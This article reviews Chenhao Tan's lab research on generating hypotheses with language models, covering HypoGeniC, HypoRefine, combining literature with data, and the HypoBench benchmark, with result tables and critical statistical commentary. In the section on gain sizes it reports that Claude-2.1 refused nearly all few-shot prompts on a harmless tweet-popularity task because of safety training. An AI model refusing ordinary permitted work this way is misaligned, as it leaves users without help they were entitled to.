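# Chenhao Tan's research on hypothesis generation with large language models

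## How HypoGeniC generates hypotheses from data

Chenhao Tan is an associate professor of computer science at the University of Chicago. Tan earned bachelor's degrees in computer science and economics at Tsinghua University and a doctorate at Cornell, taught for three years at the University of Colorado Boulder, and moved to Chicago in 2021. Much of Tan's earlier work used large collections of text to study human decisions, for instance which wording persuades people. Tan leads the Chicago Human+AI Lab, which works on explanations that help people and AI collaborate and on models that find insights in data. Since 2024, the lab has used large language models (systems such as GPT and Claude, which learn from huge amounts of text) to generate research hypotheses.

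Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, call science "curiously asymmetric" because scientists have elaborate rules for testing a hypothesis but almost none for finding one. Ideas arise "off stage", through intuition and inspiration. The two economists see this as a kind of data analysis too, which the brain performs on what it has stored. Their own study shows that a good prediction does not by itself provide a hypothesis. They trained an algorithm to predict from a defendant's mug shot whether a judge would order detention before trial. The pixels alone explained between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation, but nobody could tell what in the face mattered. People formed hypotheses only after they compared artificially altered faces and described the differences with words such as "well-groomed".

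In Tan's work, a hypothesis is a proposed explanation, in natural language, of an observed phenomenon. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark from the lab, distinguishes hypothesis generation from research ideation, which is proposing new research directions, mostly from existing papers. For example, "planets orbit the sun" is a hypothesis because it explains observations, whereas a proposal for an alternative to the transformer, the network design behind most language models, is a research idea. A hypothesis does not have to be new to science. A student's guesses about why a college rejected them also count.

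### The algorithm

*Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2024) introduced the lab's first method, HypoGeniC (Hypothesis Generation in Context). Tan is the last of the paper's five authors. The method starts from labelled examples, such as hotel reviews marked truthful or deceptive. Zhou, Liu and colleagues saw two problems with putting all the examples in one prompt and asking for hypotheses. Models may use the examples in a long prompt poorly, and a single answer comes with no measure of which hypotheses are good. HypoGeniC therefore gives the model a few examples at a time and scores each hypothesis by how often it leads to the right label.

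1. The model reads ten labelled examples and proposes hypotheses about what separates the labels. These fill the hypothesis bank, which holds at most 3 or 20 hypotheses, depending on the setting.
2. For each new training example, the program takes the *k* hypotheses with the highest reward (2 from the small bank, 10 from the large one). It prompts the model to label the example with each of them separately, checks the answers and updates the rewards.
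3. If too many of those hypotheses lead to a wrong answer, the example goes into a pool of wrongly predicted examples. The threshold rises as training goes on, so the bank changes often at first and seldom later.
4. Once the pool holds ten examples, the model reads them and proposes new hypotheses, one for the small bank or five for the large one. The pool then starts again from empty.
5. Old and new hypotheses compete on reward, and the bank keeps the best.

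The pool collects the cases that the current hypotheses fail to explain, and so directs the method toward them. But a hypothesis added late has been tested on only a few cases, all of which earlier hypotheses failed to explain, so its record is hard to compare with theirs. To make the comparison fairer, the program also tests new hypotheses on the initial examples.

The reward comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds. Always playing the machine that has paid best so far risks missing a better one, and trying them all equally wastes money. A standard solution, the upper confidence bound algorithm, gives a bonus to machines with few pulls. In HypoGeniC each hypothesis is a machine and each training example a pull, with the differences that one example tests several hypotheses at once and that new machines keep arriving. The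 reward of a hypothesis is

r = accuracy + α √(log t / n)

Here *n* is the number of training examples on which the program has tested the hypothesis, *accuracy* is the share of those examples labeled correctly, *t* is the number of training examples visited so far, and α sets the weight of the bonus. Zhou and colleagues used α = 0.5 throughout.

For example, using natural logarithms, after 50 training examples a hypothesis with 60% accuracy over 5 tests scores 0.60 + 0.44 = 1.04, while one with 70% accuracy over 40 tests scores 0.70 + 0.16 = 0.86. The less accurate hypothesis ranks higher and gets the next test because five tests are too few to estimate its accuracy well. If it had the same accuracy over 40 tests, it would score 0.76 and rank lower.

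During training each hypothesis works alone. For labelling new examples, which the authors call hypothesis-based inference, they tried four strategies:

- **Best-accuracy hypothesis:** the prompt contains only the hypothesis with the highest training accuracy.
- **Filter and weighted vote:** the model picks out the hypotheses relevant to the new example, makes a prediction with each, and the program weights the votes by training accuracy.
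- **Single-step adaptive inference:** the prompt shows several hypotheses, each with training examples on which it worked. The model finds the examples most like the new case and applies the hypothesis that goes with them.
- **Two-step adaptive inference:** the model chooses the hypothesis in one prompt and applies it in another.

The best inference strategy depends on the data. Single-step adaptive inference did best on fake reviews, where hypotheses tend to describe either truthful or deceptive reviews but not both.

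### The 2024 experiments

The researchers wanted tasks with a pattern the model did not already know, so they ruled out standard exercises such as telling positive reviews from negative ones and chose four others.

*Shoe sales* is an artificial task: predict which of six shoe colours a customer buys from their age, height, gender, hat, shirt and bag. The hidden rule is that the shoes match the shirt. *Deceptive reviews* uses 800 genuine and 800 fake reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, which people can tell apart only about as well as chance. *Headline popularity* uses experiments in which the website Upworthy showed readers different headlines for the same article, and the task is to pick the headline with more clicks. The original experiments also varied the images, which were not available. In *tweet popularity*, the task is to predict which of two tweets by the same author on the same topic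 got more retweets. Tan had built that dataset with two colleagues ten years earlier.

For each task, Zhou and colleagues drew 200 training and 300 test examples and ran three models from 2023: Claude-2.1, Mixtral and GPT-3.5-turbo. The main comparison was few-shot prompting, in which the model gets three labelled examples but no hypothesis before labelling a new one. They also fine-tuned two smaller models, RoBERTa and Llama-2-7B, adjusting their weights on the training examples. Fine-tuning often gives accurate predictions but no explanation that a person can read.

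The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Best" is the highest score across all settings, and "one hypothesis" is the score with 200 training examples and the best-accuracy strategy.

| Model | Method | Shoes | Reviews | Headlines | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-2.1 | Few-shot | 75.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 0.3 |
| Claude-2.1 | HypoGeniC, best | 100.0 | 75.3 | 61.3 | 62.0 |
| Claude-2.1 | HypoGeniC, one hypothesis | 100.0 | 67.3 | 57.7 | 62.0 |
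| Mixtral | Few-shot | 79.0 | 56.3 | 55.3 | 48.7 |
| Mixtral | HypoGeniC, best | 98.0 | 68.0 | 60.3 | 62.7 |
| Mixtral | HypoGeniC, one hypothesis | 98.0 | 61.3 | 57.7 | 59.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Few-shot | 49.0 | 55.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | HypoGeniC, best | 100.0 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 61.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | HypoGeniC, one hypothesis | 100.0 | 57.3 | 58.7 | 56.3 |
| RoBERTa | Fine-tuned, 200 examples | 100.0 | 84.0 | 49.0 | 50.7 |
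| Llama-2-7B | Fine-tuned, 200 examples | 100.0 | 88.7 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

On average over the three models, HypoGeniC's best scores exceed those of few-shot prompting by 31.7 percentage points on shoes, 13.9 on reviews, 3.3 on headlines and 24.9 on tweets. All three models found the shoe rule. Mixtral scored below 100% on this task only because it sometimes named a random colour for the sake of "variety" instead of applying the rule it had found.

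### How large the gains are

The average gain on tweets is misleading because Claude-2.1's safety training led it to refuse nearly all the few-shot prompts in that task, so it scored 0.3%, or one right answer in 300. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such refusals inflate the result. Without Claude-2.1, the average gain is about 6.5 points, from a 14-point gain for Mixtral and a one-point loss for GPT-3.5-turbo.

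Taking HypoGeniC's best score across bank sizes, numbers of training examples and inference strategies also favours the method, since some of the many combinations will do well on 300 test examples by luck. The "one hypothesis" rows are a stricter test, although they too use the better of the two bank sizes. In those rows, the average gain falls to 7.9 points on reviews and, again without Claude-2.1, to about 2.5 on tweets. On headlines, HypoGeniC scores slightly below few-shot prompting, 58.0% against 58.4%. This test puts the method at something of a disadvantage, because the authors argue that reviews and tweets need more than one hypothesis. The true gain probably lies between the two sets of figures, and choosing the strategy beforehand on separate data would have shown where.

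Chance also affects the scores, since a score near 60% on 300 test examples has a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points either way. The three real-world tasks and three models give nine comparisons with few-shot prompting. The paper reports four as significant at the 95% level: reviews and tweets, each with Claude-2.1 and Mixtral. One of the four is the comparison with the refusing model. The paper also reports headlines with Mixtral as significant at the looser 90% level, but the two 90% intervals, calculated from the published scores, overlap by about four points.

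Later evidence from the same lab suggests that HypoGeniC has a real but modest advantage over few-shot prompting. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) reran it on five datasets with GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, averaging the results over five random seeds, in *Literature Meets Data*, a paper mainly about a method that adds published papers to the data. HypoGeniC beat few-shot prompting by 5.61 points on average, but lost to it by 6.5 points on hotel reviews with Llama-3.1-70B.

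HypoGeniC beats both models fine-tuned on 200 examples by 11 to 13 points on headlines and tweets, but those models scored only 49% to 51%, no better than guessing. With 1,000 examples, RoBERTa reached 60.0% on headlines and 62.0% on tweets. HypoGeniC's best scores were 63.7% and 62.7%, and the differences are within the margin of error. Fine-tuning was much more accurate on reviews. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the fake reviews can be identified by individual words, which a fine-tuned model picks up more readily than a language model writing hypotheses. HypoGeniC's strength is that it can learn from few examples and state what it learned in words.

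The full method, which updates the bank of hypotheses, outperformed the best of the initial hypotheses by an average of 5.8 points on reviews, 8.1 on headlines and 7.0 on tweets. GPT-3.5-turbo accounts for most of the difference on headlines and tweets. Its initial hypotheses scored 44% and 45% on those tasks, worse than guessing, and it could not process the larger sets of examples at once. For the other two models, updating added an average of 2.3 points on headlines and 2.5 on tweets.

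If the model could pick, in hindsight, the best hypothesis in the bank for each test example, its accuracy would be between 84% and 89% on the real-world tasks. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign of good hypotheses. The figure is less impressive than it looks, because each task has only two possible answers, and five random guesses would include at least one right answer 97% of the time.

### Transfer to other models and other reviews

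Tan and his coauthors stress that classification is only a means, and that a good hypothesis should be useful to any reader, human or machine. They therefore had one model write hypotheses and another apply them. When Mixtral applied hypotheses from Claude-2.1, accuracy fell by only 2.3 points on reviews and 2.7 on tweets. Accuracy on reviews rose from 57.3% to 75.3% when Claude-2.1, rather than GPT-3.5-turbo, applied GPT-3.5-turbo's hypotheses. Accuracy therefore depends on the skill of the model applying a hypothesis as well as on the quality of the hypothesis, and so does HypoGeniC's reward, which is based on accuracy.

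Zhou and colleagues also tested HypoGeniC on out-of-distribution data, meaning data from a different source than the training data. They used hotel reviews from four cities and from other websites. HypoGeniC scored 74.7% with Claude-2.1, 64.7% with Mixtral and 60.7% with GPT-3.5-turbo, on average 19.1 points above few-shot prompting. Zhou and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 3.3 points compared with the Chicago reviews. Compared with the best scores in the table above, however, it fell by 1.3 points on average, while the fine-tuned models lost 10 or 11 points. Claude-2.1 with HypoGeniC therefore overtook RoBERTa (73.0%), but not Llama-2-7B (78.7%).

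The differences between inference strategies in this experiment support the idea that the useful information is in the written hypotheses. Single-step adaptive inference was the best strategy on the Chicago reviews, but its performance fell on the new reviews with all three models, by 8.3 points for Mixtral. Its prompt includes old training examples alongside the hypotheses. Strategies that applied a hypothesis without those examples mostly performed about the same or better on the new reviews.

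### The hypotheses themselves

Zhou and colleagues searched Google Scholar for studies of the same datasets and compared the published findings with the generated hypotheses. They list 26 hypotheses from the real-world tasks. Earlier work supports 12 of these, and they call the other 14 novel. The supported hypotheses include that fake reviews use more emotional terms and superlatives, and that vivid language draws clicks. The hypotheses they call novel include that truthful reviews mention the reason for the trip or a special occasion such as a wedding, that humorous or controversial headlines get more clicks, and that naming influential people brings retweets.

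"Novel" here means that a manual search did not find the hypothesis in the literature on these datasets. Some of the 14 would not surprise a newspaper editor, and none was tested in a separate experiment to establish cause and effect. The idea about special occasions is more interesting because it is specific and suggests a reason: someone inventing a stay may not think to invent an occasion for it.

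One of HypoGeniC's hypotheses conflicts with earlier research. It says that reviews mentioning past experiences or future travel plans are more likely to be truthful, whereas a 2011 study linked the word "future" to fake reviews. Tan and his coauthors note that a word count cannot distinguish a plan to travel from a vow never to stay at the hotel "in the future". A sentence can express that difference, which is a good argument for hypotheses in natural language, whichever finding is right.

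Zhou and colleagues attribute the method's success to "hallucination", the tendency of language models to produce plausible statements with no basis in fact, which users normally regard as a defect. In their account, the model combines concepts that might be relevant, and testing then shows which combinations hold. They cite the chemist August Kekulé's discovery of the structure of benzene as a human case of "hallucination". In the headline data, for example, the models proposed the plausible idea that clear, straightforward writing attracts clicks. Those hypotheses got relatively low accuracy in training, and an earlier study of the same data had found that readability reduces clicks.

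However, the experiments do not show whether the models inferred the hypotheses from the data or recalled them from training. All three real-world datasets were public before the models existed. The paper argues that zero-shot and few-shot scores are too low for the models to have memorised the answers, and that the novel hypotheses were not in the literature. The low scores make it unlikely that the models knew the labels, but the models may still have been trained on the published findings, which 12 of the 26 hypotheses match.

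"Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models" responds in its limitations section to the objection that some accuracy gains are not significant. It argues that the benefit lies in the quality of the hypotheses, which accuracy may not reflect because language models reason imperfectly. This is a fair point, and the jump from 57.3% to 75.3% supports it. But it also counts against the method, because HypoGeniC keeps or discards hypotheses by accuracy and so may discard a good hypothesis that the model applies badly.

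Zhou and colleagues say they limited the work to social science because mathematical and physical hypotheses are hard to put into plain language. A run with GPT-3.5-turbo took about an hour and a half and cost $2.05 on average. Their most serious warning is that HypoGeniC has little protection against stereotypes. If the examples seem to confirm a prejudice about a group of people, the method can turn it into a hypothesis and reward it for predicting well. Hypotheses may also reveal personal information in the data. They say that using HypoGeniC in real-world settings without proper oversight could be harmful, and recommend that people work with the system to check that its hypotheses are ethical and unbiased.

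## Combining published literature with data

HypoGeniC learns only from labelled examples and does not use published research, even on subjects such as fake reviews that researchers have studied for years. In *Literature Meets Data*, Liu and colleagues looked for a way to use both. They presented the paper in Vienna in July 2025 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Tan is again the last of five authors.

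Hypotheses drawn from papers build on established knowledge but may not fit new data. Hypotheses drawn from data fit the examples the model has seen but may not generalize. For example, a pattern in reviews of Chicago hotels may not hold in other cities. Tan's team expected published findings to steer the model toward patterns that generalize.

### Two ways of joining papers and data

For each task, the researchers searched Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar by hand and collected up to ten papers. A language model summarised each paper, focusing on one question, such as what helps a reader tell a truthful review from a deceptive one, and leaving out technical details. In literature-based generation, the model then writes hypotheses from these summaries alone. GPT-4o-mini's hypotheses were often too short to apply, so on three of the four tasks the researchers had it add examples from its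 own knowledge, which means those hypotheses are not based only on the papers.

The first way of adding data is HypoRefine, an extension of HypoGeniC. The model uses both the paper summaries and the first ten examples to fill the hypothesis bank. Later, whenever the pool of wrongly predicted examples is full and the model has proposed new hypotheses, it revises them six times before they compete for a place in the bank. The revisions alternate between using the wrongly predicted examples and using the summaries, starting with the examples. The prompts allow the model to change even the topic of a hypothesis. Because the last revision always uses the summaries, a pattern found in the data can be lost.

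Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect with an idea about hotel reviews that both the literature and the data suggested. From data alone, HypoGeniC proposed that truthful reviews mention both good and bad aspects of a stay, while deceptive ones are one-sided. HypoRefine added an example, "The location was fantastic, but the air conditioning was broken", and a reason, that one-sided reviews may be an attempt to manipulate the reader's emotions. These additions make the hypothesis easier to apply and closer to an explanation. Liu and colleagues also say that HypoRefine incorporated a point from the literature, that fake reviews may promote a competitor, but the refined hypothesis does not mention competitors.

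The second way, the union, leaves the hypotheses as they are. The reward depends only on accuracy on the data at hand, so a hypothesis from the literature can be replaced by one that fits those data better but would do worse on other data. To avoid this, the program builds two banks separately, one from papers and one with either HypoGeniC or HypoRefine. A model compares the hypotheses within each bank in pairs, and where one implies another, the program keeps the one with the higher training accuracy. The program then fills a final bank of 20 with the ten most accurate hypotheses from the HypoGeniC or HypoRefine bank and ten chosen at random from the literature bank.

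### Accuracy on new data

The team tested the methods on five datasets. One was the hotel reviews, and two contained short stories written from the same 800 prompts by people or by a language model (Llama-3.1-70B in one dataset and GPT-4o-mini in the other). In the fourth, the task is to predict which of two short texts people judged more persuasive, and in the fifth, it is to predict whether the writer of a Reddit post is under stress.

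The main measure was accuracy on out-of-distribution data. Hypotheses about Llama's stories were tested on GPT's, and vice versa. Hypotheses about stress came from forums on anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder and domestic violence, and were tested on posts from forums on relationships and homelessness. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B each wrote hypotheses and then labelled new examples with all 20 hypotheses in the prompt.

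The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the two models. The story columns are labelled by the model whose stories were used to generate the hypotheses. The literature-based competitors include NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions from uploaded documents, and HyperWrite, a commercial writing assistant that can generate hypotheses.

| Method | Reviews | Llama stories | GPT stories | Persuasion | Stress | Average |
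|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, no hypotheses | 59.2 | 54.3 | 59.7 | 83.4 | 64.6 | 64.2 |
| Few-shot | 67.1 | 60.8 | 70.1 | 85.2 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| Literature alone | 61.7 | 49.5 | 51.8 | 79.7 | 66.9 | 61.9 |
| NotebookLM | 55.4 | 49.3 | 51.2 | 68.3 | 64.4 | 57.7 |
| HyperWrite | 60.1 | 50.2 | 53.3 | 82.8 | 71.6 | 63.6 |
| HypoGeniC | 68.6 | 80.2 | 73.3 | 85.3 | 76.0 | 76.7 |
| HypoRefine | 75.0 | 61.2 | 65.0 | 88.3 | 78.5 | 73.6 |
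| Union with HypoGeniC | 73.1 | 82.2 | 73.9 | 88.3 | 75.4 | 78.6 |
| Union with HypoRefine | 74.5 | 61.0 | 64.3 | 89.1 | 77.0 | 73.2 |

Hypotheses from the literature alone did worse on average than no hypotheses at all. Some of those from the commercial tools could not have helped because they required information the model lacked. NotebookLM generated the hypothesis that genuine reviews appear at varied times of day, and HyperWrite that they include relevant images, but the model had only the text of each review. These hypotheses may be true, but they fail here because the tools were not built for this task.

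Liu and colleagues report that combining literature and data beats few-shot prompting by 8.97 percentage points, literature-based generation by 15.75 and HypoGeniC by 3.37. These figures use the best of the three combined variants for each dataset and model, chosen after the results were known. The comparison with literature-based generation is still demanding, because it also uses the best of the three literature-based methods each time. When the same variant is used throughout, the union with HypoGeniC scores 1.9 points higher than HypoGeniC alone, while HypoRefine scores 3.1 points lower and the union with HypoRefine 3.5 points lower.

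The evidence for even the 1.9-point gain is weak, because all of it comes from two of the ten combinations of dataset and model. Accuracy rose by 11.7 points on reviews with Llama and by 7.7 on persuasion with GPT-4o-mini, while the average change across the other eight was about zero. These two were also the only cases in which HypoGeniC scored below few-shot prompting, so both gains started from a low base. The paper's significance tests compare the methods with few-shot prompting, not with HypoGeniC.

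However, a user could choose a different variant for each task. The paper also reports accuracy on test data from the original source, which a user could measure before moving to new data. Choosing the variant that scores best on this test data for each task gives a gain of 3.0 points over HypoGeniC on the new data. Most of the reported advantage therefore remains when the choice does not depend on results from the new data, though the user must first run and compare all three variants. Running all the pipelines with GPT-4o-mini costs only about $0.60. In a later retest for HypoBench, Liu and colleagues found a larger average gain, about 4.3 points, with three models but only 0.1 with a fourth, Qwen.

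The team also had each model apply the other's hypotheses, using the best combined variant. Accuracy on out-of-distribution data stayed 3.76 points above few-shot prompting. The worst case was again AI-generated text, where hypotheses that Llama had derived from its own stories gave 81.3% accuracy when Llama applied them and 57.0% when GPT-4o-mini did. Liu and colleagues suggest that language models are better at recognising their own writing.

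### Why refinement failed on AI-generated text

HypoRefine's average obscures opposite results on different tasks. It beat HypoGeniC by an average of 3.9 points on reviews, persuasion and stress, but lost by 13.6 points on the two sets of stories. With GPT-4o-mini on Llama's stories, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 55.3%, close to guessing.

Liu and colleagues think the papers are the likely cause. Research on detecting AI-generated text has concentrated on detectors that give no readable reasons, so the summaries contained few features a reader could look for, and revising good hypotheses to agree with them made the hypotheses worse. Literature alone scored at or near chance on both sets of stories, which fits this explanation. The success of the union with HypoGeniC also fits, since the union adds hypotheses from the papers without changing those from the data.

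Weak literature may do harm, but other results in the paper's appendix show that it cannot be the whole explanation, because how much harm it does depends on the model and the wording of the prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the prompts without changing the task, HypoRefine's accuracy with GPT-4o-mini on GPT's stories rose from 63.3% to 83.3% with one set of wordings and fell to 56.0% with another. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, HypoRefine beat HypoGeniC by 11.0 and 2.3 points on the two sets of stories but lost to it by 7.8 points on reviews.

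The union with HypoGeniC is also sensitive to prompt wording. On Llama's stories with GPT-4o-mini, it scored 83.0% with the original prompts, 80.3% with one paraphrase and about 49% with each of the other two. Liu and colleagues call their method robust because accuracy fell by only 0.20 points on average over 90 such comparisons, but that average hides large gains and losses that cancel out. Accuracy fell by five points or more in 19 of the 90, so a researcher who runs the method once, with one set of prompts, may see a much larger drop than the average.

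### Tests with people

The paper's other main contribution is a test of whether the hypotheses help people. The researchers recruited 60 participants through Prolific, a website for finding study volunteers, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Each participant judged 14 texts, deciding either whether stories were written by a person or by GPT-4o-mini, or whether hotel reviews were genuine, and earned a ten-cent bonus for each correct answer. One group had no help, while participants in the other first read three hypotheses and reported which, if any, they had used for each text.

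The hypotheses came from the union with HypoRefine. The team chose them partly by ablation, removing hypotheses from the bank to find those whose absence most reduced the model's accuracy. They write in their limitations section that "subjective judgment" also played a part, and defend this as the essence of future collaboration between people and AI, which is close to Tan's wider case for human judgment. The study therefore tested hypotheses a researcher had approved, rather than the method's unfiltered output.

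With the hypotheses, accuracy rose from 58.86% to 73.05% on stories (p = 0.01) and from 57.14% to 64.58% on reviews (p = 0.04). Participants reported using at least one hypothesis for more than 90% of the texts. The most popular hypothesis for stories was that AI writes more formally than people, with a less conversational tone and fewer idioms. All participants in the assisted group called the hypotheses helpful to some degree, and over 40% called them very or extremely helpful.

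The result for stories is notable because models did badly with the same variant. On GPT's stories, GPT-4o-mini scored 63.0% with the full bank, slightly below few-shot prompting, and Llama scored 65.7%, ten points below. The people had only three selected hypotheses and the comparison is loose, but it supports the lab's earlier argument that a model's accuracy can understate how useful a hypothesis is to a human reader.

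The result for reviews is weaker. With two tasks tested, a common correction for multiple tests would require p below 0.025, and only the result for stories meets that threshold. The groups were also small, with 25 people without help and 22 with it after exclusions. Attention checks removed five people from the assisted group and one from the other. Inattentive people tend to guess, so removing more of them from the assisted group may have raised its average a little.

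A bigger limitation is that the comparison group got no advice. Three tips from a magazine article on spotting fake reviews might have helped as much, as might having to consider specific features of each text before answering. No group received hypotheses from HypoGeniC alone or from the literature alone, so the study doesn't show that combining them caused the gain. Liu and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and say they had too few participants to detect a difference between HypoRefine and HypoGeniC.

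In a second study, 30 people with graduate degrees in the social sciences read summaries of existing findings on deception and rated hypotheses from HypoRefine and the two commercial tools on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Source of hypotheses | Clarity | Novelty | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypoRefine | 4.22 | 2.85 | 4.21 |
| NotebookLM | 3.71 | 3.01 | 3.65 |
| HyperWrite | 3.08 | 2.15 | 3.32 |

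HypoRefine scored significantly higher on clarity and plausibility. NotebookLM scored slightly higher on novelty, but the difference was not significant, and Liu and colleagues remark that a hypothesis can more easily be novel if it does not have to be plausible. On their scale, 3 means "moderately novel", so raters found HypoRefine's hypotheses clear and believable but not very new. The team chose the hypotheses for rating by hand, so it may have unintentionally favoured its own method.

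The third study tested whether papers and data supply different ideas. Participants saw pairs of hypotheses, one from the literature and one from HypoGeniC, and judged whether the second added meaningful information to the first. Three people judged each of 50 pairs, and a majority found new information in 84% of the pairs on deception and 80% of those on AI-generated text. "New" means absent from the other hypothesis in the pair, not new to science. The figures are hard to interpret without a baseline, because two hypotheses drawn at random from the same bank would usually differ too, once duplicates were removed.

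None of the three studies tested whether scientists make discoveries with the hypotheses. Participants in the first study labelled texts whose correct labels the researchers already knew. Work by other groups comes closer to scientific practice. *Augmenting Research Ideation with Data* found that researchers proposed better ideas about climate negotiations when they could see a language model's ideas together with related data and a preliminary check. Its comparison group also worked without assistance.

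In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) asked professors to judge 25 generated hypotheses about persuasion in online discussions. The professors rated 88% of them moderately or strongly novel. The team then ran an experiment with a large consumer brand to test generated hypotheses about what makes people sign up through a form, and reported an effect of +344%. Their hypotheses came from a different system, which runs statistical tests on each hypothesis before accepting it, so the result does not apply to HypoRefine or the union.

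## How to tell whether a hypothesis is good

Expert ratings are slow to collect, and an expert can find a hypothesis novel without knowing whether it is true. HypoBench, which Tan's lab released in April 2025 and revised in February 2026, prioritizes explanatory power. Liu and colleagues argue that a hypothesis must account for the data before its novelty has scientific value, and they treat novelty as a separate, often subjective question. Science needs both explanatory power and novelty, since a hypothesis adds nothing if it is false or if everyone already accepts it.

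### Data with known answers

HypoBench contains 194 datasets in 12domains. Seven domains use real data, including the reviews, headlines and tweets used in the earlier papers. A new task is to predict from a paper's abstract whether it was among the most or least cited in its venue and year. Nobody knows the true explanation of such outcomes, so with real data the researchers can only measure how well hypotheses predict the outcomes.

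The other five domains are synthetic, so Liu and colleagues know the rule behind the outcome and can check whether a method finds it. They are presidential election voting, personality, college admission, shoe sales and a marine ecosystem. There is less variety than one might expect from 194 datasets, because 154 of them are versions of the election and personality tasks.

For the election task, a language model writes political features, such as "opposes tax cuts for corporations", and templates for posts with blanks for those features. A program fills the blanks with every combination of features and uses a formula with random weights to assign each post to a type of voter. The model under test receives only the finished posts and their labels, so it has to identify attitudes to corporate tax as a feature before it can work out which voters hold them. Political common sense may not help,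 because the weights are random.

College admission is simpler, since the model reads a list of each applicant's details. In the base version, applicants with an A in maths get in and all others do not. Liu and colleagues make the task harder in four ways:

- **Noise:** they flip 10%, 20% or 30% of the decisions, so that some applicants with an A fail to get in.
- **Distractors:** they add 3, 6 or 10 details that have no effect on the decision, such as family ties to the college.
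- **More features:** 5, 10 or 15 details matter, among them the English grade and recommendation letters.
- **Interactions:** the rule combines conditions, for example an A in maths and at least one publication. The decision tree behind the rule is up to four levels deep.

Each version also has a counterintuitive twin, in which, for instance, applicants with an F in maths get in.

### The hypothesis discovery rate

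To score a method on synthetic data, Liu and colleagues use the hypothesis discovery rate:

HDR = feature discovery rate × relationship correctness

The feature discovery rate is the share of true features that the hypotheses mention. Relationship correctness is the average score, from 0 to 1, for how well the hypotheses describe the effects of those features. GPT-4o gives these scores in steps of 0.25. If the true rule requires an A in maths and two publications, a hypothesis that mentions only the grade scores 0.5.

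Suppose that five features determine admission and a method finds three of them, with relationship scores of 1, 1 and 0.5. The feature discovery rate is 3/5 = 0.6, relationship correctness is 2.5/3 = 0.83, and HDR is 0.6 × 0.83 = 0.5.

HDR measures recall, the share of the truth that a method recovers, but not precision, the share of the method's hypotheses that are true. If the method in the example had added 17 false hypotheses about irrelevant details, it would still score 0.5. The judge also counts a feature as found even if the hypothesis reverses the feature's effect. When allowed 20 hypotheses, HypoGeniC found 93% to 98% of the true features on average, but its relationship correctness was only 0.43 to 0.48, so its HDR depends mostly on relationship correctness.

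The judge, GPT-4o, is less reliable on relationships than on features. Two people assessed 100 pairs of true and generated hypotheses without seeing GPT-4o's scores. On features, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.80 between the two people and 0.71 between GPT-4o and the people. On relationships, weighted kappa was 0.86 between the two people but 0.64 between GPT-4o and the people, and GPT-4o came within one step of their consensus in 78% of cases. This agreement is good enough to compare averages over many datasets, but small differences in HDR mean little.

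### What HypoBench found

The table gives the range across four models: GPT-4o-mini, Qwen-2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and a version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Accuracy is measured on out-of-distribution data from the real tasks, and HDR is averaged over the synthetic datasets. Both are percentages.

| Method | Accuracy, real tasks | HDR, synthetic tasks |
|---|---|---|
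| Few-shot prompting | 65.7–72.5 | no hypotheses |
| Hypotheses from the task description alone | 62.4–63.4 | 14–24 |
| Hypotheses from one prompt with examples | 61.6–74.5 | 29–31 |
| Iterative refinement | 63.6–70.5 | 18–21 |
| HypoGeniC | 70.0–77.8 | 41–46 |
| Literature plus data | 74.9–78.0 | not tested |

Hypotheses generated from both literature and data performed best on the real tasks with all four models. A small Llama model fine-tuned on many more examples scored 84.7% on data from the original source, compared with 76.0% for the best hypotheses. On out-of-distribution data it scored 77.3%, slightly below the best hypotheses, so much of what it had learned beyond them did not carry over to new sources.

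On the synthetic tasks, HypoGeniC with the DeepSeek model recovered 93.8% of the true hypotheses in the simplest cases and 38.8% in those with the deepest interactions, where it was still the best of the four models. Rules with two conditions caused no difficulty, and Qwen and Llama scored higher on them than on rules with one. The DeepSeek model's hypothesis discovery rate (HDR) fell to 40.0% with noise and 38.3% with distractors. GPT-4o-mini's HDR fell from 75.0% to 36.2% with noise and 41.7% with distractors.

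A model's prior beliefs affect its score. Without any data, the models' guesses reached an HDR above 50% on the simplest admission and shoe tasks, but stayed below 20% on elections and personality. A high score on college admission may therefore reflect prior belief as much as discovery. The counterintuitive versions separate the two. When the rule was simple, every model except GPT-4o-mini could still learn that an F in maths gets an applicant in. As the rules grew more complex, average HDR fell below 15%. This is a serious weakness in a scientific tool, because a new hypothesis is most valuable where the data contradict what people expect.

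No method led on both novelty and plausibility. GPT-4o rated the hypotheses for the real tasks on a scale from 1 to 5. Hypotheses from the literature alone were the most plausible (4.17 on average) and the least novel (2.07). Those from iterative refinement, which rewrites hypotheses after wrong predictions, were the most novel (2.80) and the least plausible (3.75). Iterative refinement also recovered fewer true hypotheses on synthetic data than a single prompt with examples did, so ranking the methods by novelty would have put one of the weaker ones first. Liu and colleagues did not check GPT-4o's ratings against human ratings and call them preliminary.

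The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores do not measure what current models can do. The 2026 revision added a run with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, on a small set of synthetic datasets. o3 read all the training data at once and wrote 20 hypotheses. It found 99% of the features, but its relationship correctness and HDR were both 0.52. On college admission, it scored 1.00 with trees two levels deep, 0.45 with three levels and 0.25 with four.

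### Prediction and cause

On real data, HypoBench measures explanatory power by how accurately a model predicts using the hypotheses. As with HypoGeniC, a good hypothesis can therefore score poorly because the model misapplies it. Hypotheses that GPT-4o-mini wrote gave 75.3% accuracy when GPT-4o-mini applied them and 64.5% when Llama did.

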